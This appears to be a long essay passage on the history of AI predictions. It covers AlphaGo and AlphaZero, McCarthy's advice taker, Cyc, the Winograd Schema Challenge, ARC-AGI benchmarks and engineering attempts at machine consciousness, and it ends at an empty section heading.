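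In Monte Carlo search, a program simulates many games from the current position and runs more simulations of the moves that win more often. If one move wins 60 of its first 100 simulated games and another wins 30, most of the next simulations start with the first. Earlier programs chose the moves in these games largely at random or by simple rules. Because each game ended with a known winner, the programs had less need for an evaluation function, but games between weak players are a poor guide to what strong players would do.

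AlphaGo added two neural networks. The policy network suggested moves worth trying. DeepMind trained it on 30 million moves from games between strong human players until it could predict the player's move 57% of the time, compared with a previous record of 44%. It then improved by playing against versions of itself. The value network learned from these self-play games to estimate the winner directly from a position. Its training needed only the positions and the results, so nobody had to explain what makes a group of stones strong.

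The networks reduced both the number of moves searched at each turn and how far ahead the program had to search. If a program searches all 200 moves at each turn, looking 14 moves ahead produces about 10³² positions. If it searches only five, it produces about six billion. The value network can then evaluate those positions without playing every game to the end. Fotland's program had already considered only five or ten moves at a time, but AlphaGo usually kept the right ones. Silver and Hassabis reported that its policy network could beat leading programs without looking ahead at all, and that the full program on a single machine won 499 of 500 games against them.

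All of this used methods that were public when Coulom made his forecast. A commenter on the May 2014 blog post that quoted him asked whether anyone had tried combining deep neural networks with learning by trial and error. The commenter thought the results would be interesting but would not match the best programs.

Simon concluded from experiments with William Chase that an expert's intuition is the recognition of familiar patterns. They showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds. Grandmasters could put about 24 of the 25 pieces back correctly, and weekend players six or seven. When the pieces were in random places, the grandmasters did hardly better than the others. AlphaGo's success fits Simon's idea better than Deep Blue's did, because a policy network does something similar to this recognition. But the network learns the patterns from examples, whereas Simon's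 programs relied on people to work out what the expert recognises.

In 2017 DeepMind extended the method to other games with AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, from the rules and games against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it searched 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program that it beat. McCarthy had been right that champion-level chess needed far less searching than Deep Blue did, although AlphaZero needed a great deal of computing to learn the game. He had been wrong that a Go program had to divide the board into parts, at least as an explicit step, because DeepMind's programmers wrote no such step.

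The *New York Times* reporter who interviewed Hut in 1997 had written that a computer beating a Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as human intelligence. In a 2016 article reprinted in the *Deccan Herald*, he said this no longer seemed so true, and Hut admitted he had been "way off". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told the reporter that AlphaGo could not apply what it had learned even to a similar game with different rules. AlphaZero only partly overcame this limitation. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it as the first program to be both general and strong, because the same design worked for chess, shogi and Go. But DeepMind had to train it separately for each game, and the version that had mastered Go could not play chess.

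## Common sense and everyday reasoning

For checking predictions, common sense means the unstated knowledge that people use about objects, other people and events, and the conclusions they draw from it. Someone who hears that it rained all night knows that the washing on the line is wet. Bar-Hillel gave up on fully automatic translation because machines lacked this kind of knowledge (his box in the pen was an example) and he saw no way to supply it, although John McCarthy had already proposed one.

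### McCarthy's trip to the airport

McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1959) described a program called the advice taker. It would store its knowledge as sentences of formal logic, so that people could improve it by telling it things instead of rewriting it. McCarthy defined a program as having common sense if it could deduce for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it was told and what it already knew.

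His example was a man at his desk at home who wants to go to the airport. The argument takes about two dozen lines of logic, but its main steps are:

1. The man is at his desk and the desk is at home, so the man is at home.
2. The car is at home too, and people can walk between any two spots at home, so he can walk to the car.
3. His home and the airport are in the same county, and people can drive between any two places in the county, so he can drive from home to the airport.
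4. Walking to the car and then driving will get him there, so he should start by walking to the car.

Bar-Hillel replied in the published discussion that the paper belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas", which I. J. Good had recently proposed. He pointed out that a taxi might be cheaper and that the premises omit the time, although the right decision depends on when the man has to be at the airport. McCarthy answered that he had meant the example as a way to think about kinds of reasoning, not as a practical problem.

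Bar-Hillel's main objection was harder to answer. McCarthy had picked out the premises himself, and Bar-Hillel asked how a machine with millions of stored facts would find the few it needed. He did not think any program could ever sort all the facts in the universe into those relevant to an arbitrary problem and those that were not. McCarthy had left the question of how to select relevant facts for another paper.

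They also disagreed about what would happen as the examples grew. McCarthy accepted that practical problems would need a more complicated model, but he thought the small example already contained the conceptual difficulties. He expected that solving them would let people "increase the complexity of the model easily", but he gave no date.

Another participant, Oliver Selfridge, made the opposite criticism to Bar-Hillel's. He thought McCarthy was wrong to take deduction for granted, because a mind has to build its own logic. Language models, which learn from examples how to draw conclusions, are closer to Selfridge's view than to McCarthy's.

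### The plan for Cyc

The largest test of McCarthy's claim was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in September 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Lenat's earlier programs had made discoveries for a while and then stopped. He concluded that a program learns at the edge of what it already knows, so one that knows little learns slowly. Expert systems had a related weakness. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987) that a program for diagnosing skin diseases might decide that a rusty car had measles.

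Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, planned to encode a one-volume encyclopedia by hand, along with everything its writers assumed readers already knew. The first article they tried was about coke, the fuel made by heating coal without air. To understand it, a program needs to know that half a piece of coke is still a piece of coke, and that industrial processes generally produce something worth more than the ingredients. Another example was a pair of sentences saying that Napoleon died on St Helena and that Wellington was saddened. A reader assumes that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. To explain how he heard it, the team had to write down facts about fame, rivalry and why people pass on news.

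The researchers planned to first encode about 400 articles, each of a different type. From 1988 to 1993, between 10 and 50 less specialised workers would add the other 30,000 or so by copying and editing the entries for similar articles. Most articles were one paragraph long, and Lenat and colleagues expected each worker to encode a paragraph a day. At that rate, the work would take about 150 person-years, or five years for a team of 30.

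The estimate depended on later articles requiring far fewer new common-sense concepts than early ones. In 1985 the average article required dozens, but Lenat and colleagues guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would fall to one new concept for every ten articles.

They also wrote that AI had understood enough about representation and inference "for many years", but that nobody had sat down and done the work. So they thought the project was easy in that it needed no new idea, though they knew it would be slow and expensive. In 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum went further and hypothesised that intelligent behaviour needs no sophisticated, undiscovered method of control, and that only knowledge was missing. They estimated that a writer can assume readers share "perhaps a few million" pieces of this knowledge.

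Two years later, Lenat (1989) reported in *When Will Machines Learn?* that Cyc had half a million entries. He expected about 5 million by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994. He thought that at roughly that point it would become cheaper to let Cyc learn mostly on its own from online texts. He jokingly answered the title's question with the date 1 September 1994.

### How Cyc reasoned

Cyc first stored knowledge in forms, one for each concept, with slots for properties such as colour. This worked for describing coke, but it was awkward for statements relating three things, such as Austin lying between two other cities, and for statements about what one government believes another wants. By the late 1980s the team had moved to a much more expressive language based on formal logic.

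Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain the reasoning with a question about a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The program argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose that the person is not smiling.
2. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so the person loves the daughter.
3. People who see an event know who did what, so the person knows that the daughter has just walked for the first time.
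4. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and it makes people happy when someone they love accomplishes something significant. So the person is happy.
5. People smile when something makes them happy. This contradicts the supposition, so the person is smiling.

Cyc can print all of these steps and the source of each rule, so its mistakes are much easier to trace than a neural network's. But most of the rules are only usually true. Lenat (1995), in a later article also called *CYC*, gives the example that people can usually see each other's noses but not their hearts, with heart surgery as an exception. Cyc therefore assigned each assertion to one or more contexts and compared the arguments for and against a conclusion when they conflicted.

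Cyc often produced arguments of a hundred steps, and each step raised the chance of an exception, much as errors built up in M.I.T.'s chain of vision programs. The risk is smaller when many steps are definitions or arithmetic, which have no exceptions.

The more serious problem, as Bar-Hillel had predicted, was the number of possible inferences. According to Lenat and Marcus, a single step of reasoning from everything in Cyc's knowledge base could generate tens of billions of new conclusions, almost none of them relevant to any particular question. Cyc's general theorem prover could in principle handle every question, but it was far too slow. Lenat noticed that it had been used as a last resort for more than a million queries in a row and had run out of time on all of them. His team turned it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

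In practice, Cyc relied on specialised reasoners, each quick at one kind of problem. One stored chains of locations in advance, so it could immediately infer that Austin is in the Milky Way. Another balanced chemical equations. Cyc had 20 such reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. When Cyc was too slow in a new application, its team asked human experts how they avoided such long reasoning, and often wrote another reasoner based on the answer.

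This kept Cyc working, but new fields could again require skilled labour, one of the two bottlenecks the project was meant to remove. It also counts against the 1987 hypothesis, because the team needed more than knowledge and had to keep inventing ways to use it quickly. McCarthy's expectation that complexity would be easy to add was not met either.

### What Cyc cost and delivered

Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the total cost at $200 million and concludes that the project failed. The table compares the 1980s forecasts with Liu's figures and those Lenat gave in 1995 and 2023.

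| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | About 150 person-years to enter the encyclopedia (made in 1985) | About 100 person-years by 1995 and 2,000 by 2023 |
| Size | About 50 million entries by the end of 1994 (made in 1989) | About 1 million hand-written assertions in 1995 and 30 million by 2025 |
| Learning mostly by reading | Around the end of 1994 (made in 1989) | In 1995, Lenat had high hopes for the next ten years; it had not happened by 2025 |

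The first two comparisons are somewhat unfair to Lenat. The 150 person-years covered the routine entry of articles but not the researchers' work. He also argued in 1995 that the number of assertions was misleading, because one general rule could replace a million specific ones. For example, a rule that different professions rarely overlap makes it unnecessary to enter that surgeons are rarely masons. That is a good reason to prefer fewer assertions, but in 1989 Lenat had used the number of entries to predict when Cyc would start to learn on its own.

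Learning by reading is therefore the fairest criterion. In 1989 Lenat allowed about five years for it, and Cyc had still not done it 36 years later, so the delay ratio is above 7. If any program counts, the ratio is about 6, because GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had learned a great deal of everyday knowledge from text. Measured from the project's start in 1984, with ten years allowed, the ratio is above 4 for Cyc and about 3.6 for any program. Even if any program counts, Lenat loses credit for the method, because GPT-3 learned from text without a hand-written foundation.

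To his credit, Lenat wrote in 1995 that he had begun with little chance of success and had seen no alternative. Cyc also found customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc spotted a possible case of insider dealing. It had learned from an organisational chart that two people once sat next to each other, and inferred that they knew each other. This is real everyday reasoning, but outsiders had little chance to find out how widely Cyc could do it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls Cyc's reception outside Lenat's company lukewarm, and suggests this was partly because the system was closed.

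### The trophy and the suitcase

Lenat also claimed in 1995 that statistics about which words occur together could not settle what some pronouns refer to. His example was a pair of sentences in which police arrest demonstrators "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated violence". People know at once who "they" are in each case. Lenat wrote that the task became trivial for a program that knew a few things about police and demonstrators.

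The example comes from Terry Winograd's thesis, published in 1972. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test made of similar pairs of sentences. His best-known sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase. The test-taker sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and must say what the pronoun refers to.

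*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains why this seemed to rule out shortcuts. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gives the same answer for both sentences in a pair, so it is right half the time, no better than guessing. Levesque also excluded pairs that a program could solve by simpler means. He rejected a pair about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills can't be pregnant. He also rejected one about a racing car that passes a school bus because "it" is going fast or slow, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Without such clues, it seemed reasonable in 2011 to think a program would need common-sense knowledge.

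At a competition in 2016, no program did much better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first score above chance, 57.1%, to 2018. In May 2019 a system built by Vid Kocijan and others reached 72.5%, and in November another team reached 90.1% with a network called RoBERTa. RoBERTa had learned to fill in missing words in a very large amount of text, and the team then trained it further on about 40,000 similar pronoun problems.

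A network that predicts missing words can learn much more than which words occur together, which Lenat rightly said was not enough. Text about suitcases, boxes and garages is easier to predict if the network represents, at least roughly, which things are inside others and which are bigger. Training also adjusts the network so that the words of a sentence tend to activate useful associations. It therefore doesn't have to solve Bar-Hillel's problem by sorting every fact into relevant and irrelevant. Relying on these associations is far less reliable than a perfect division, which Bar-Hillel thought impossible and which people can't make either.

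### Did passing the test show common sense?

Kocijan and colleagues say that passing the Winograd Schema Challenge does not show that a program has common sense. Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped to develop the challenge, whose creators originally believed that a program able to pass would know a good deal more than the test required. Other researchers had objected long before any program came close, so the criticism was not just a response to programs passing. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that people would find clever brute-force techniques for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Two months later Ed Hovy, who worked on language processing, said that a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge with the right resources, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built his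 system.

The test was also weaker than it looked. Davis could write about three pairs an hour, so the standard set had only 273 sentences, and it was often hard to tell whether a pair met Levesque's conditions. The team that reached 90.1% had written a much larger set of similar problems, called WinoGrande, and removed many that a program could solve through word associations. Their best score on that set was 79%, compared with 94% for people.

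The underlying disagreement is about how much can be inferred from a test score about abilities the test doesn't measure. A person who can tell why the trophy doesn't fit can almost certainly also pack a suitcase. Nobody had shown that a program with one of these abilities would have the other, and the programs of 2019 plainly did not have both. The result refuted the claim that a program needs explicit knowledge to solve such sentences, but it was weak evidence of common sense in general.

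In 2013 Charles Ortiz and others suggested making programs explain their answers. Current language models can do this for a new sentence, and can discuss what would happen if the suitcase were made of rubber. This is much better evidence than the original score, but explanations are hard to mark, and a fluent one may not describe how the model reached its answer.

### Puzzles that reading cannot answer

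François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, designed a different kind of test in 2019, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour in every area that a line completely encloses. The puzzles need only very basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so a model gains little from having read about trophies or demonstrators. They therefore test how well someone works out a new rule, but not most of the knowledge that Lenat tried to write down.

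The first version of ARC-AGI remained hard for AI systems for about five years, until an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024, using a very large amount of computing. Chollet and colleagues then made ARC-AGI-2 harder for machines, while checking that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. In May 2025 they reported that o3 had scored 3% on the new version. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on it.

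ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games that have no instructions, so players have to work out the controls and the goal themselves. People could solve all of the games, but the leading models scored under 1%. The score depends on how few moves a player needs compared with people, so a model can finish a game and still score low. Eight months later, Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. On a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, Astra scored 100%.

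The gap between Astra's two scores can be interpreted in two ways. The setup, which is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game, can affect what the model remembers between moves. One interpretation is that the model could already solve the games but the standard setup hindered it, much as a blurred screen would handicap a person. The other is that the people who adapted the setup supplied part of the ability themselves, and a model that needs such help may need it again for the next unfamiliar task. The second interpretation seems right for predicting how a model will cope alone in a new situation. But the 100% matters more for predicting what developers can build, because they can adapt the setup for their own products too.

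### Everyday errors in 2026

Lenat and Marcus reported in 2023 that ChatGPT told them Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then said there was no way to know whether he dies in the play. Leading models no longer make such crude mistakes, but many of them still got wrong a question that spread online in February 2026. The question was whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away.

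Opper, a company that gives developers access to AI models, tried the question on 53 models, and most recommended walking. Walking is sensible for almost any other errand of that length, but here it leaves the car at home. McCarthy's advice taker would have avoided this mistake if someone had given it the premise that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed there.

On a pessimistic reading, this was the failure critics of language models had described for years. The models matched the question to many familiar ones about short distances without checking the answer against the purpose of the trip. The missing fact is so obvious that people rarely write it down, which is why Lenat argued for entering such facts by hand.

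The optimistic reading is that the models had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it. A model that recommends walking usually answers correctly when asked whether the car has to be at the car wash. More than a quarter of the people in a survey Opper reported also chose walking. Several of the models answered the original question correctly every time.

The optimistic reading, that the models knew the obvious fact but overlooked it, fits the evidence better. It is less reassuring about how they will behave, because an assistant that overlooks a fact gives the same bad advice as one that never learned it. The original question, like Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen, is now too widely discussed to show whether newer models have improved. Testing them requires new questions that depend on an equally obvious but unstated fact.

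## Consciousness as a component that could be added

Some engineers have treated consciousness as one more part to build into a machine, like memory or sight. They usually don't separate the claim that people can program a certain design from the claim that a machine with this design would have experiences, meaning that being the machine would feel like something. Anyone can check the first claim by looking at what the engineers built, but there is no agreed criterion for judging the second.

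Gamez reviewed the field in *Progress in machine consciousness* (2008) while working on one of its projects. He distinguished between machines that behave as conscious people do, machines with particular mental abilities, such as imagination, and machines whose design copies a supposed cause of consciousness in the brain. A team can build any of these without the machine feeling anything, just as a computer can model the price of gold without containing gold. He also cited the philosopher David Chalmers's suggestion that even thermostats may have simple experiences, which would mean that engineers built machines with experiences long before anyone tried to.

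### Minsky and McCarthy on self-awareness

Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy both thought that machines could be self-aware, but their claims were more guarded than "easy" suggests. In the early 1980s Minsky saw no special problem in giving machines insight into themselves, once they had enough common sense to understand how simple AI programs work. He added that nobody yet knew how to give them that much common sense.

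By 1998, when *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase* appeared, Minsky denied that consciousness was a single thing that could be added to a machine. He thought the word covered perhaps 40 or 50 different mechanisms, many of which keep track of what a person has been doing and thinking. Without such a record, a machine that fails to solve a problem may try the same thing again. He guessed that explaining the brain would take several hundred new ideas.

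Minsky also rejected the separate question about experience. When philosophers said that a machine could work just like a brain and feel nothing, he answered that they were assuming what they wanted to prove. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims to have shown that machines can't be conscious, but an engineer can't use it to work out which of the 40 or 50 mechanisms a machine needs before it feels anything.

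McCarthy (1995) made a more specific proposal in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*. The physicist Roger Penrose had concluded that AI researchers had no idea how to make a program aware, and McCarthy replied, "Here's how it can be done". He outlined a robot that, like his advice taker, stores its beliefs as sentences of logic. The robot can reason with a sentence only after it enters a part of memory called its "consciousness". Its conclusions go into the same part and displace older sentences. The robot can also add sentences about the room by looking around, and about its own goals, intentions and beliefs by observing itself.

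One of McCarthy's examples is a robot that notices it doesn't know somebody's telephone number. This is hard because the robot has to show that no number follows from its beliefs, and if those beliefs contradict each other, everything follows from them. The robot therefore needs to know that its beliefs are consistent, but Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent logical system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. McCarthy avoided this problem by letting the robot conclude only that if its beliefs are consistent, the number doesn't follow from them.

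This was an outline of a method, with no date, and McCarthy did not claim that anyone had carried it out. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), he wrote that a robot would need "quite a lot" of self-consciousness and acknowledged that programs with much of it did not yet exist. In *Notes on Self-Awareness* (2004), he expected human forms of self-awareness to be difficult to program even in the most advanced logical systems. In a talk that August, he called some parts easy, such as knowing the battery level and how much memory was left. He also did not promise that robots would have experiences. He thought that if private sensations exist, a robot could probably do everything people do without them.

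### A workspace that found jobs for sailors

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. On this theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work in parallel and mostly unconsciously. They compete to put information into a shared workspace, which sends the winner's information to all the others. A person is conscious of whatever is in the workspace.

Stan Franklin, at the University of Memphis, built this design into IDA, a program that assigned US Navy sailors to new posts when their tours of duty ended. Suppose that a sailor emails to ask for a post in Florida. Putting together the accounts by Gamez and by Aleksander, in *Reverse Engineering the Mind*, IDA would handle the request roughly like this:

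1. Small programs called codelets turn the email into concepts, such as the sailor's skills and the place.
2. Other codelets watch for events that need wider attention. One notices that no suitable post in Florida is open, and joins up with the codelets that hold the relevant facts.
3. This coalition competes with others, such as one that has noticed a deadline for the sailor's orders. The strongest wins.
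4. IDA broadcasts the winner's information to every codelet.
5. Each codelet that can use the information responds. One may find a vacancy in Georgia, and another may recall that the sailor wants to stay near the coast.
6. The responses form new coalitions and the cycle repeats, until one possible action, such as offering the post in Georgia, has built up enough support for IDA to take it.

The broadcast lets otherwise separate processes work on the same problem. In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues simulated people naming the ink colour of a word, such as "red" printed in blue. Their network could do easy tasks with its specialised processes alone, but when the word and the ink conflicted, it succeeded only by using the workspace. This is decent evidence that a workspace is useful for hard tasks, though it leaves open how the workspace relates to experience.

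In the 2001 abstract *“Conscious” Software Agents*, Franklin put "conscious" in quotation marks and said he meant only that the program IDA implemented Baars's theory. He expected the technology, if it succeeded, to automate the work of many people who handle information. *The Role of Consciousness in Memory* (Franklin and colleagues, 2005) reported that IDA was doing a real personnel task for the Navy. Franklin's group later developed a successor, LIDA, with more emphasis on learning.

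Igor Aleksander, an engineer at Imperial College London, went further and gave two reasons for saying that IDA had a mind. He argued that it replaced a caring human being and that caring requires conscious understanding. He also pointed out that Franklin had started from a psychological theory of consciousness when designing it. Neither reason seems good. A sailor may feel well looked after by a carefully written form letter, and basing a system on a theory of consciousness doesn't in itself give the system experiences. Franklin was more cautious. IDA might represent Florida only by the symbol "FL", with no sense of what being there is like. He thought it unlikely to have experiences, though he did not entirely rule them out.

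### Machines designed to be conscious

Aleksander's own machine was Magnus, a network of artificial neurons. He argued in *The ghost in the machine* (Times Higher Education, 1994) that it would be easier to understand consciousness by building an artificial version first than by starting with living brains. A screen displayed everything that Magnus was "thinking", so he said he could "know directly what it is like to be Magnus". But the screen could only show what the network represented, not whether there was anything it was like to be that network. He conceded that he meant "artificial consciousness" partly as a metaphor.

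Seven years later he wrote in *Conscious Machines?* that no machine yet built could be described as conscious, which must include Magnus. He still saw "no real barrier". If critics thought that a robot with the right mechanisms would still lack some ingredient, he wanted them to prove that the ingredient was necessary. This puts all the burden of proof on the critics, but an engineer who says that a machine feels pain is also making a claim, and the lack of a refutation is weak support for it.

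Aleksander then listed five things he considered necessary for consciousness: perceiving oneself in an outside world, imagination, attention, planning and emotion. He built small networks with modules for perception, memory, emotion and action, and used them to model problems such as the distorted vision of some people with Parkinson's disease. Gamez observed that these networks have the potential to be conscious according to Aleksander's theory. Aleksander had therefore supplied both the networks and the test for them. Georgetown had the same weakness when it chose its own Russian sentences, but the problem is worse here because nobody could try Aleksander's networks on new material.

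At Nokia, Pentti Haikonen designed a network in which sight, sound and touch constantly influence each other and a thought becomes conscious when the modules all focus on the same thing. He was still working on it in 2007, and Gamez could not tell how much was complete. By 2011 the network controlled XCR-1, a small three-wheeled robot that had gripper hands and talked to itself.

Other projects made similar progress. CyberChild, a simulated baby with a stomach and a bladder, could lift its bottle, but it depended on making a human operator understand what it needed, and it "died" if its blood sugar ran out. Rodney Brooks's humanoid robot Cog, at M.I.T., could do many things separately, but its systems interfered with each other when they ran together. The project behind CRONOS, a British robot with a human-like skeleton, had a £500,000 grant and a fixed end date of July 2007. The robot was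 meant to try out actions in a simulation of its own body before doing them. With a few months left, its engineers had finished the robot and the simulator but still had to set up the experiments and look for signs of consciousness.

The clearest result came from a much simpler simulated robot. Tom Ziemke and colleagues (2005) gave it one network that turned sensor readings into movements and another that predicted the next reading. When they replaced the real readings with the robot's own predictions, it moved in much the same way as before. The robot had a kind of imagination, in that it could act on readings it never received.

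Few people in the field doubted that the larger goal was possible. In May 2001 about twenty scientists, engineers and philosophers spent three days at Cold Spring Harbor discussing whether a machine could be conscious. Holland (2003) recalled in his *Editorial Introduction* that all but one raised their hands for yes at the end. But the Swartz Foundation's *Final Report of the Workshop* (2001) records a disagreement about what would make a machine conscious. Most participants thought a machine would meet the basic conditions once it could reason about itself, introspect and interact meaningfully with people. Others said that none of this would by itself produce feelings. The vote therefore showed agreement only that a conscious machine was possible in principle.

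### A machine's model of its own attention

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano tried to explain something more modest than experience, which is why people say they have it. His attention schema theory starts from the body schema, the brain's rough model of where the limbs are, which helps it to control them. He proposed that the brain has a similar model of its own attention. A machine built on this theory would look at an apple as follows:

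1. Signals about the apple compete with signals about everything else in view. The apple's signals win and get most of the processing, which is what attention means here.
2. A separate part of the machine keeps a simplified description of this state: what the attention is on, how firmly, and what might pull it away.
3. The machine uses the description to control its attention, for example to keep it on the apple when a light flashes.
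4. The description leaves out the competing signals, because they are no use for control. It represents attention as a simple, invisible hold on the apple.
5. When someone asks the machine about itself, it answers from this description. It reports that it has an inner awareness of the apple, and it cannot find any mechanism behind the awareness.
6. It applies the same kind of model to other people, and predicts what they will do from what they seem to be aware of.

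In 2017 Graziano proposed this as a plan for engineers and argued that existing technology was good enough to build a machine that believes it is conscious in the way people do. He set no deadline. In 2021 he and Andrew Wilterson trained a simple simulated agent to catch a ball while controlling a small, movable window of attention. The agent did well with a model of where its attention was and badly without one. This result supports step 3, but the agent could not talk, so the study did not test the more interesting steps.

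Critics object that Graziano's theory explains only the talk about experience. Graziano would reply that there is nothing else to explain. If he is right, the engineering claim and the claim about experience are the same claim, and people could score it. But scoring it this way requires accepting his theory, which many philosophers reject.

### The bet in Bremen

The best-known claim about consciousness with a date attached concerns brains. In Bremen after a conference in June 1998, the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet Chalmers a case of fine wine that within 25 years somebody would find the brain activity that goes with consciousness. Koch had been searching for it with Francis Crick. He later said he had expected it to be a "piece of cake", according to ZME Science's *Philosopher outsmarts brain scientist in decades long consciousness bet*.

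Reports of the bet's terms differ. In the journalist Per Snaprud's version, Koch bet that someone would discover "a specific signature of consciousness in the brain". Nature's *Decades-long bet on consciousness ends* (2023) describes it as a bet on finding the mechanism by which neurons produce consciousness. A signature is much easier to find than a mechanism, and a lenient judge might have awarded Koch the bet for a measure that Adenauer Casali and colleagues published in 2013. The measure is based on the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse, and it distinguishes people who are awake from people in deep sleep or under anaesthesia.

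Koch and Chalmers judged the bet themselves, however, and agreed on 23 June 2023 that Chalmers had won. They relied partly on an experiment designed by supporters of two rival theories, who had agreed on their predictions beforehand. One theory was a version of the global workspace in which information spreads widely through the brain, including the front. The other was integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect each other as a whole, and predicts that it occurs mainly at the back of the brain. Neither theory won outright, as Quanta Magazine reported in *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023). The full results, published in 2025, covered 256 people. The researchers did not find the sustained synchrony at the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicted, and they mostly failed to find the burst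 of activity that workspace theorists expected when a picture disappeared.

Koch's claim is still open, so its delay ratio is above 1.1. So far, that is a smaller miss than most in the history of AI. He promptly made the same bet for another 25 years, and Chalmers accepted. Even if Koch wins the second bet, the result may not tell us much about whether machines are conscious, since a computer could lack the pattern that marks consciousness in neurons either because it feels nothing or because it works differently.

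### Is the right computation enough?

In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, tried to make it easier to assess whether a machine is conscious. They drew up a list of 14 features that several scientific theories of consciousness, including the global workspace and attention schema theories, suggest are important. For the global workspace, these include several specialised systems working in parallel, a bottleneck that limits what gets through, and a broadcast to all the systems. An assessor examines how an AI system works and counts it as a stronger candidate for consciousness the more of these features it has. The method doesn't rely on behaviour, because language models learn from human writing and can imitate the way conscious people talk.

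Deciding whether a system has the bottleneck, for example, takes considerable judgement. In a language model, each layer adds its results to a stream of numbers that all later layers can read. This resembles a broadcast, but the stream is not obviously narrower than the layers that feed it, so there may be no competition to get in. Butlin and colleagues concluded that no system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness.

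Butlin and colleagues also found no obvious technical barrier to building systems with the features on the list. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) reports this as a finding that, according to a wide range of mainstream scientific views, there is no obvious barrier to creating conscious AI. The qualification matters because Butlin and colleagues assumed, as a working hypothesis, that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Without that assumption, their finding is only about what engineers can build, and doesn't address whether the resulting systems would be conscious.

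Lenore and Manuel Blum, both theoretical computer scientists, argue more boldly in *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024) that conscious machines are bound to come. Their argument rests on a simple formal machine they defined. Its many processors submit information to a knockout tournament, and the winning piece goes to all of them. The machine also builds models of the outside world and of itself, with labels in an internal language that combines words, images and sensations. The Blums argue that it broadly matches the main scientific theories of consciousness and that engineers could clearly build it.

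Their formal definition improves on a vague description because other people can check whether a given program satisfies it. But they also need the premise that any machine satisfying it would feel something, and a more precise definition cannot establish that. A prediction that something is "inevitable" also gives no date, so no delay can prove it wrong.

The philosopher John Searle rejected the premise in 1980. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese in a room, following rules for answering Chinese messages. The answers could be perfect, yet the person would understand none of them, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for a mind. Some critics reply that linking the symbols to sights and sounds would give them meaning. Gamez instead points out that Searle accepts that brains, which are physical objects, cause consciousness. Computers are physical objects too, and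 until somebody knows which property of brains causes consciousness, nobody can say that computers lack it. This seems right, but the same ignorance is equally a reason not to claim that a computer has that property.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth suggests that experience is closely tied to being alive, which computers are not. In his account, a brain's most basic task is to predict and regulate the body that keeps it going, while a language model has no metabolism to regulate and nothing at stake. If he is right, improving a program wouldn't make it conscious, just as improving a simulation of a storm wouldn't make it wet. Seth presents this as a serious possibility and doesn't claim to have proved it.

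Integrated information theorists disagree with both camps. They think consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware, so two machines could run the same program and give identical answers while only one of them was conscious. Koch and Giulio Tononi, the theory's founder, think an ordinary digital computer has little or no consciousness, whatever program it runs. But the theory doesn't rule out conscious machines. In an October 2025 draft of his book, Schwitzgebel interprets the theory as implying that some existing AI systems are slightly conscious, and that engineers could easily design systems with as much consciousness as they liked.

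*Can Machines Be Conscious?* (Koch and Tononi, 2008) proposed testing a machine by showing it varied pictures and asking it to describe what was happening in each. Koch and Tononi thought this would require the kind of integrated knowledge that conscious people have. General-purpose AI models now do this well in most cases, but hardly anyone who accepts integrated information theory takes that as proof that the models are conscious, because under the theory consciousness depends on the chips, not on the descriptions. Machines can also now discuss themselves and talk meaningfully with people, which were conditions from the 2001 workshop, but people still disagree about whether machines feel anything.

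### What models report about themselves

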